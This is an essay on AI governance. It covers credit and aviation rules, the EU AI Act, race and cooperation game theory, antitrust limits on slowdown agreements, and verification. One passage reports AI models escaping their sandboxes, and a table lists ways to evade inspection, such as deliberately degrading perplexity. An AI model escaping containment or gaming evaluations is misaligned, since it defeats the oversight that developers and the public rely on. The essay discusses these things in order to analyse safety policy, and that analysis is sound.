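The duty to explain has not kept neural networks out of lending. Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, patented a network constrained so that the score can never get worse if a factor such as the payment record improves and nothing else changes. That makes it much easier to give reasons that an applicant can act on. The duty therefore changed how some companies build networks, as well as giving lenders a reason to keep their scorecards.

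It is unclear how many lenders would have switched to less readable models without the rule. Banks also have to satisfy supervisors who examine their models, and scorecards work well on the small tables of data that lenders use. If a network would improve loan decisions only slightly, a lender has little to gain from using one, even without a duty to explain those decisions. The rule may have lasted partly because lenders lose so little by obeying it.

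The most recent changes concern discrimination. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule disadvantages one group. In November the bureau proposed removing this kind of claim from Regulation B. The risk of such claims had given lenders a reason to examine their models closely and look for fairer alternatives, so removing that risk makes an opaque model somewhat less risky to use. But the proposal did not change the duty to give reasons, which limits the choice of model more.

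The European Union's AI Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, which brings duties to keep records, manage risks and allow human oversight. None of these duties would prohibit using a neural network. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

### Why neural networks struggle to qualify for aircraft

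Aviation has the closest thing to a rule that favours explicit programs. For large airliners, regulators expect any failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can show this by testing alone, because even with no failures, it would take about three billion hours of tests to be 95% confident, or some 340,000 years on a single machine.

Regulators judge aviation software by how the developer wrote and checked it, not by a measured failure rate. The main standard is DO-178C, and its strictest level, Level A, covers software whose failure could cause a crash. Developers must link every requirement to the code that carries it out, and all code back to a requirement. They must also show that their tests thoroughly exercise the program's logic.

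Suppose a program allows an action if the aircraft is on the ground and either the speed is low or the pilot has pressed an override. At Level A, the tests must show that each of these three conditions can change the result by itself. Four well-chosen tests are enough, because the logic is all in the code.

A neural network's logic is in its parameters. The code that runs it mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a handful of test inputs may execute every line. Executing every line shows almost nothing about whether the network will recognise a runway in fog. An engineer also cannot link one parameter out of a million to a requirement, because no single parameter has a separate function.

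The developer could fix the network's parameters before installation, so that it always gives the same output for the same input. That removes one worry about unpredictable behaviour, but it doesn't show what the network will do with an input that nobody has tried.

European and American regulators are looking for another way to certify machine learning in aircraft. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed guidance for machine learning that helps a pilot or works alongside one, and left more autonomous systems for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in 2024 that favours starting with less critical uses. The roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning, which are much harder to approve. Neither document gives developers a routine way to certify a neural network for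 a function whose failure could destroy an airliner.

A designer can also surround a network with conventional software. The network might suggest where to land, while a simpler certified program checks that the aircraft stays within safe limits and takes over if it doesn't. This is a hybrid in the strict sense, and ARIA's gatekeeper would have applied the same idea to more powerful AI.

Aviation standards also reward proofs directly. A supplement to DO-178C, published in 2011, lets developers replace some tests with formal verification. A proof that saves months of testing is worth paying for, even for an aircraft maker with no interest in changing AI.

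### Which rules created a niche

| Rule or purchase | Government's power | Where the technology spread | Likely course without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | Almost the only buyer at first | Nearly all electronics | The same chips, some years later |
| Ada | A large buyer in a much larger market | Aircraft, industrial control and medical instruments | Much more C in weapons software |
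| Reasons for refusing credit | Binding on all lenders | Little beyond lending | More networks without constraints, by an unknown margin |
| Aircraft software certification | Can keep an aircraft on the ground | Mostly aviation and related safety-critical work | Earlier use of networks in critical functions |

Only the chips spread widely. Civilian customers, like the missile designers, wanted more reliable electronics in less space, and the Apollo and Minuteman programs bought the chips while they were too expensive for anyone else. Program-based AI would also need a second market. Once government orders had made checkable systems cheap, companies would have to want them for their own reasons, such as lower insurance premiums or fewer security breaches.

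The rules on credit and aircraft protected explicit programs that companies were already using, such as scorecards and conventional flight software. Anyone proposing a neural network had to justify replacing them. A rule that reserves a job for explicit programs is easier to introduce before neural networks have taken the job over. In customer service or translation, where companies already depend on language models, such a rule would force them to give up systems that work.

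Both rules also lasted for decades, whereas the Ada mandate lasted only fourteen years. Regulators had an independent reason to keep the rules, because borrowers want explanations and passengers want safe flights. Nobody outside the Pentagon had a comparable interest in which language its programmers used.

### What the EU asks of general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested each model, give other companies the information they need to use it safely, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

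The Act places further duties on developers of models that it treats as a possible risk to society as a whole. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk, although the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any serious risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

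A company can meet all of these duties with a scaled neural network. The threshold determines who has to do the extra work, but it does not prescribe how to build the system. A program-based system that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train could fall under the same rules as a network of that size, and the company would get no credit for people being able to read the system's decisions.

The threshold might give a company some reason to use less computation, but the easiest way to do that is to train networks more efficiently. At the pace of improvement that Shah and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The Commission can change the threshold to keep up, and it can add a model to the list because of its capabilities.

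The Act gives explicit programs one small advantage. Its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, so a hand-written program may be exempt from all its duties. But the Act still treats a system that draws its own conclusions from stored knowledge as AI, whether or not it is easy to check. CLARA and similar programmes are meant to produce systems of this kind.

Testing and reporting duties may still affect research a little, because a developer that has to explain how it reduced a serious risk will value better tools for understanding its networks. Most of the resulting spending will probably go towards making networks safer, as most of Anthropic's safety spending does.

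### Laws that would require a guarantee

A law could go much further and require proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful chips run only code that comes with a proof that it meets safety requirements. The rule would not mention neural networks, but nobody can prove much about a large one, so it would rule out running large networks directly until somebody could. It would favour programs that networks had written.

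*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes the same parts as ARIA's original plan: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. As in that plan, the guarantee can be a probability.

A law that required a numerical guarantee for AI would be stricter than aviation regulation. Aviation regulators set a numerical standard for the aircraft but accept evidence that its software was developed carefully, because they don't trust anyone's estimate of how often software will fail. AI developers would have to supply a guarantee for a newer technology that makers of flight software don't have to supply after forty years of certification.

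### Whether anyone can specify the world well enough

Critics object that nobody can write a good enough model of a patient, a city or a conversation. For example, the specification for an AI that controls an insulin pump might set a minimum blood sugar of 4 units, because too much insulin can lower blood sugar to a dangerous level. But the effect of a dose varies with the patient's meals, exercise and general health, and an illness may change it in a way the model leaves out.

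Dalrymple and colleagues' approach lets the model include uncertainty, so the proof covers a range of possible worlds and doesn't need an exact prediction. Suppose the patient's blood sugar is 8 and one dose could lower it by anything from 1 to 4. The system can prove that one dose is safe, since the level would not fall below 4. It cannot prove that two doses are safe, because they might lower the level to 0. If doctors could show that a dose never lowers this patient's level by more than 2, the system could safely give two.

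A less certain model can still support a valid guarantee, but the system has to be more cautious. That caution carries a performance penalty, meaning the ability, speed or revenue a developer gives up by choosing the safer design. With an insulin pump, the patient may have high blood sugar for longer. If the true effect of a dose can reach 5, the proof fails whatever the verifier concludes. The pump would need a monitor that detects when readings fall outside the model's range and stops the insulin, and stopping it would have to leave the patient no worse off.

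This is a good answer for pumps, power grids and aircraft, where engineers can measure what matters and have a safe state to fall back on. It is a much weaker answer for a general assistant, because the same paragraph of chemistry may help a student or a poisoner, and engineers can't write a formula that separates the two uses based on the words. A specification broad enough to rule out every harmful answer would also rule out most of the useful ones.

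Supporters can reply that nobody has to specify every human value. A law might let the most powerful systems produce only things that people know how to check, such as software with proofs of correctness or plans for a power grid. These systems could still do plenty of valuable work, but the law would prohibit most of what people now pay to use language models for, effectively banning much of the industry. A government would need an extraordinary reason to impose it, and some companies would look for foreign models.

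The timing of a requirement also matters. The Pentagon required Ada in 1983, when the compilers were barely usable, and early users who had a bad experience were slow to come back. Thirty-one waivers were enough to make the rule look sound on paper. If a government required guarantees for general AI today, it would have to either stop the technology or exempt nearly everyone.

A narrower law could start with the kinds of software that existing tools can already verify. Claude has proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, so a regulator could plausibly require similar proofs for software that handles untrusted data in hospitals or power stations. The regulator could later extend the requirement to AI controllers for machines with well-understood physics, as developers learned to prove properties of those controllers. It would need specialists who could tell a useful specification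 from an empty one. The Pentagon lacked such expertise when it had to judge requests to avoid Ada.

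## Why a company or country that switches alone may be outcompeted

A law binds only the companies that a government has power over, and a grant may reach only one developer. Everyone else can keep scaling, and could take customers, staff and investors from those that stop. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when this would happen and what a government could do about it.

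### Two developers and one choice

Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep scaling or switch to program-based systems. The numbers in the table are invented and stand for everything a developer cares about, including its profits and the harm it would suffer in an AI disaster.

| | B switches | B scales |
|---|---|---|
| A switches | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
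| A scales | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If developer B switches, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by scaling and 3 by switching. If B scales, A gets 1 by scaling and 0 by switching. Scaling is better by 1 in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore scale and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both switched. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will switch still gains by scaling.

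Suppose a government pays A 1.5 to switch. Switching then gives A 4.5 if B switches and 1.5 if B scales, so A switches. B keeps scaling, and its gain rises from 1 to 4. Any subsidy above 1 makes A switch, but B gets most of the benefit.

A charge of 1.5 on scaling works better if it applies to both developers. Each then gets 2.5 from scaling if the other switches and −0.5 if the other scales, compared with 3 and 0 from switching, so both switch and neither pays the charge. Subsidising both to switch would also work, but it would cost the government 3 in total. If the charge applies only to A, however, A switches and gets 0 while B scales and gets 4. A country that regulates only its own developers puts them in A's position.

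The result changes if scaling alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid systems that nobody can check. A developer that expects its rival to switch now does better by switching too (3 instead of 2), but one that expects its rival to scale should still scale (1 instead of 0). If *p* is the chance that the rival switches, switching is better when:

3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > ½

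To switch, each developer now needs only to think that the other is more likely than not to do the same, and a believable public commitment might provide that assurance without any subsidy. Dalrymple's plan for gatekeepers relied on a situation like this, though ARIA has since judged an international consensus less likely.

Developers also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose they play the original game every year, and each switches until the other cheats by scaling, then scales forever. If a gain next year is worth half as much as the same gain today, switching every year is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, or 6 in total. Cheating brings 4 in the first year and 1 in each later year, which is worth only 5 in total. But if the other developer takes two years to notice, the cheater gets 4 twice and its total rises to 6.5, which is more than it would get by switching. Cooperation can therefore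 depend on how quickly each developer can detect what the other is doing.

Developers would find it harder to choose between paradigms each year than a repeated-game model assumes, because one that has replaced its staff and tools can't cheaply change back. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that very rapid progress would make the game more like a single round. If one year's lead decides the outcome, other developers can't punish a cheat the following year.

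### How a race erodes safety

In the two-developer game, a developer either switches or doesn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how much safety to give up. In their model:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds powerful AI first.
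4. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose five such bitter rivals compete with µ at 2, and no team knows how capable any of them is, including itself. If all of them choose full safety, a team that lowers its own level by 0.01 becomes 0.005 more likely to win. A win is worth 1 more to it than a loss, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.005. It would have won one race in five anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 ÷ 5 = 0.002. The team gains 0.003 overall, so every team cuts safety.

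In this example, the teams stop cutting safety at a level of 0.4, where a win succeeds only 40% of the time and the chance of disaster is 60%. The extra chance of winning from a further cut is then worth 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002, which equals what a team would lose by making it. For *n* teams, the level at which they stop is µ ÷ (*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

The next table applies the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive, with µ at 2 throughout.

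| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more information all raise the chance of disaster here. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the leader always wins, but it takes as many risks as it needs to stop the runner-up from overtaking. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.1.

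However, more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and differences in capability are large, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Full information can also be safer than private information when µ and enmity are both low.

If choosing programs over networks counts as choosing safety, the performance penalty is the one point that a completely safe team loses from its score. Halving that penalty has the same effect on risk as doubling µ. For the five bitter rivals who know nothing, halving it lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, and the risk disappears once the penalty falls to 40% of its original size. A funder that cannot stop the race could therefore make it safer by funding research that makes checkable systems cheaper or more capable. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest directing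 research towards approaches in which teams gain very little by taking risks.

The model is deliberately simple, in that the teams race once, for a single prize, and everyone knows how much safety a given precaution adds. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no finish line, and that later entrants to a market often do better because they can learn from the leader. They say their own analysis examines the more pessimistic scenarios, and the same caution applies here.

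### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety, each of which corresponds to a number in the two-developer game. The examples in the last column apply these conditions to a switch to a different approach to AI.

| Condition | In the game | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The chance that the rival switches | Outside evaluators inside each company |
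| Shared upside | The 3 each gets if both switch | Buyers who pay more for guarantees |
| Low exposure | The 0 for switching alone | A guaranteed customer |
| Low advantage | The 4 for scaling alone | A charge, or liability for accidents |
| Shared downside | The 1 each gets if both scale | Better evidence of the danger to developers themselves |

These conditions don't always reinforce each other. Suppose a defence ministry promises to buy program-based systems, which raises the gain from switching alone from 0 to 2. A developer whose rival scales now gains more by switching (2) than by scaling (1), but a developer whose rival switches still gains more by scaling (4) than by switching (3). The result is a protected niche, in which one developer serves the ministry and the other keeps the rest of the market. Trust doesn't contribute to this result. A developer that becomes more confident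 that its rival will switch has more reason to keep scaling.

Industries have sometimes managed to police themselves. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme run by American chemical companies, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can punish companies. An agreement between AI developers would probably also need a regulator to enforce it.

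### Whether the safer design costs more

All of this assumes that switching reduces performance. In some markets the disadvantage may be small, or switching may even be an advantage, because buyers will pay for a guarantee. Ammann mentions balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials as work where organisations need numerical assurances before they can rely on AI. A developer that could provide those assurances would gain by switching, whatever its rivals did.

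Such markets may not be large enough to redirect a frontier developer. Ammann is looking for uses with benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend £500 million on computing in less than a week.

Buyers will also pay for safety only if they can recognise it. Askell and colleagues argue that customers cannot judge a complex AI system, any more than passengers can judge the software in an aircraft, so a careful developer may go unrewarded. A proof helps because a buyer can check it without trusting the seller. But the buyer still has to understand what the proof covers, and has little reason to pay to protect other people.

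Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a company can gain by moving first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, though it is plausible where skilled staff are scarce. But copying a safety practice is much easier than copying a paradigm, and a program-based laboratory would mostly attract people who already wanted to work on programs.

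A change that saves developers money would not put those who switch alone at a competitive disadvantage. Case and Danger propose ways for language models to convert themselves into hybrids, which they describe as compatible with business incentives. Their sketch combines a language model that writes code with their own program search and DreamCoder, an earlier system that builds a library of reusable pieces of code.

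A model that checks the same kind of invoice every day, for instance, could write a program for the job and use the network only for unusual cases. If the program handled 90% of the invoices at almost no cost, the computing bill would fall by about 90%. The program search that Case and Danger built was also cheap to run, but few commercial jobs resemble its puzzles.

A developer that charges for each use of its model would lose revenue this way, but one that charges a fixed monthly fee would keep the saving. It may also need the chips this frees up. OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it was short of computing power, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). So this is one of the few ways to get to a hybrid without an agreement between rivals. But a developer could use the chips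 it saves to train a larger network.

### OpenAI's pause and the proposals that followed

In August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI later said that a September pause, which followed an agent's escape from a training sandbox, came "at a real competitive cost". Competition evidently does not rule out every unilateral sacrifice, at least after a frightening accident. But a developer that pauses keeps its staff, chips and methods and can resume whenever it likes, whereas switching to programs would put most of those at risk.

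At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, although Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult. That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan. Developers would first let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

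Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, and he wants to use that time to study and safeguard models of the current kind. The delay could still help a rival approach. At the pace Shah and colleagues cite, networks become about 2.8 times as efficient to train every year. A year without that progress would keep the gap between networks and the rival from widening by that much. But a slowdown might not stop research into more efficient training, and Amodei does not propose one that would.

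In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that a shared limit could be based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better, so developers would agree on a score that none would go below until it could understand and monitor its own models well enough to continue.

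Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that developers need shared rules so that the cautious ones are not left behind, which is what happens to the lone switcher in the game. But as Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without a penalty, the proposal offers only assurance, which is enough if scaling alone is worth 2 but not if it is worth 4.

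Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate, and that relying on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage of training that perplexity measures.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence of how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose about half as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall. If the leading models behaved the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Improvements that now take a year would take nearly two, with an uncertainty range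 of 1.3 to 2.9 years.

A limit on perplexity is still the closest thing so far to a charge on scaling, because it restricts what developers can gain by training ever larger networks on text. It would encourage them to look for improvements elsewhere, possibly in better programs. But Kaplan is probably right that most would turn to reinforcement learning first, because they already have the staff and software for it.

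Publishing the scores also shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Pachocki acknowledged this but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). In the race model, such openness usually makes things worse, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks. Openness may be worthwhile if it leads to an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach.

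### When an agreement might be illegal

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, much as it forbids them to fix prices, because both leave customers with less for their money.

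Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers' lawsuit makes Amodei's worry seem reasonable, whether or not they win, because even a public statement can lead to years in court. Pachocki proposes that each developer adopt the limits individually, which may be legally safer than signing a joint agreement. But the protection would be limited, since the subscribers sued over public statements.

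Whether an agreement is legal depends largely on which test a court applies. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, whatever the reasons behind them, and judge others by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published a proposal for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to announce that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also thinks the law can allow joint testing and shared information without abandoning its basic principles.

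A joint pause is harder to defend under antitrust law than joint testing, and another article in Lawfare describes it as the sharpest form of the problem. It might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because the rule does not allow the defence that competition itself is dangerous. An agreement to stop selling scaled networks would conflict with that precedent.

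A broad antitrust exemption would be risky because large developers could use safety as an excuse to agree on prices or keep newcomers out. Most of the antitrust experts who replied to a US Chamber of Commerce survey, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Supporters of program-based AI face a further risk, since the companies negotiating a common design would specialize in neural networks and would be unlikely to choose a standard that made their expertise worthless.

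A law avoids the antitrust problem because companies can obey it without making an agreement with each other. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American government could already require its companies to slow down, with almost no preparation, and suggests starting with a temporary pause. Amodei now also wants legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. Both proposals would apply the same rule to every American developer, though neither specifies what kind of system to build.

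### Rules that stop at the border

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that an American regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which he does not expect to adopt the same rules (Fortune, 2026). Askell and colleagues raised a related worry in 2019, noting that AI companies can generally move to another country. Economists call it leakage when a rule only moves an activity to places the rule doesn't cover.

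AI customers can switch to a foreign rival without relocating, because Chinese developers release models whose parameters anyone can download. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale in early December. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

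American companies already use Chinese open weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, published by the news site The Record in November 2026, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor have adopted them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. No rule pushed these companies away from American models. If a law made American models noticeably worse or more expensive, more companies would presumably do the same.

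If American developers stopped improving their models while Chinese developers continued at the same pace, the free Chinese models would overtake the American ones in about three months. It might take longer, since followers progress partly by copying what works from the leader and would slow down if the leader stopped. But replacing the dominant paradigm would take years, so a national ban on scaling would almost certainly give foreign networks time to take over.

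Acemoglu and colleagues found that rich countries could sometimes avert an environmental disaster by acting alone, because others would copy their clean technology. Other countries might likewise copy programs if one country made them better than networks at general work, but at present they are copying scaling.

Leakage is a much weaker objection to rules about use. If a regulator requires proofs for software that controls a power station in Ohio, a Chinese network without a proof is just as illegal there as an American one. Foreign airliners already have to meet the same certification standards as domestic ones. The House chairmen likewise want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. Such rules can protect a niche while the rest of the world keeps scaling, but they are hard to enforce on office work, where an employee can secretly run a downloaded model.

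### What an inspector would have to check

The Lawfare article on joint pauses quotes a leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A developer would behave this way in the version of the game where assurance that others will slow down is enough for it to do so too. That assurance depends on verification, and how hard verification is depends on what the agreement covers.

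Large training runs leave physical traces. The run of 10²⁶ operations costed earlier needed 30,000 chips for more than three months. At about 1.3 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, the chips would use as much electricity as roughly 30,000 American homes. An inspector could count the chips, compare the electricity bills with the developer's records and ask what each large run was for. But a limit on computation alone, like the EU's threshold, becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around ever larger training runs would work poorly if developers found other ways to improve their models.

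Inspecting a developer's chips would not reveal which approach it uses, because the same chips can train a neural network, run it, or search for proofs. It is also unclear what would count as a program, since a neural network is itself a program that multiplies and adds a very large number of stored values. A developer could write ten readable lines of code that pass every difficult question to a network, and call the result program-based. An agreement would therefore have to specify which decisions the readable code makes and what someone must be able to prove about them.

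| What the agreement limits | What an inspector checks | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Chips, electricity and records of training runs | Train more efficiently |
| Perplexity | The model's predictions on text it has never seen | Make the model predict badly on purpose, or improve it by other means |
| The design of systems in use | A proof, and that the running system matches it | Prove something trivial |
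| All use of scaled networks | Everything the developer does with its computers | Describe the training run as something else |

An agreement about systems in use is the most promising way to regulate design, because rivals can check each other's proofs without trusting each other. Ammann points out that anyone checking another party's proof also needs good reason to believe it describes the system in front of them. She suggests that methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, could help companies protect their secrets. These methods still need work before they can handle large systems.

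Proofs cannot rule out that a developer is training a large network somewhere else. If the agreement allows networks to write the programs, the developer has a legitimate reason to train one, and an inspector can't tell from the electricity bill whether that network will write programs or replace them. The inspector would have to examine the training code and track how the developer uses the finished network.

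Evaluators who work inside a developer could do this, and Amodei considers them essential for verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic plans to let evaluators monitor how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. If developers agreed on how to distinguish networks meant for direct use from networks that only write programs, evaluators could also record how much computing power goes into each.

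Two governments that distrust each other would find this much harder to accept. The White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei, but that is a much smaller step than letting Chinese officials read an American developer's code. Governments could start to verify a limit on computation by counting chips and measuring electricity use, whereas verifying a ban on scaled networks would require each country to show the other its most valuable research.
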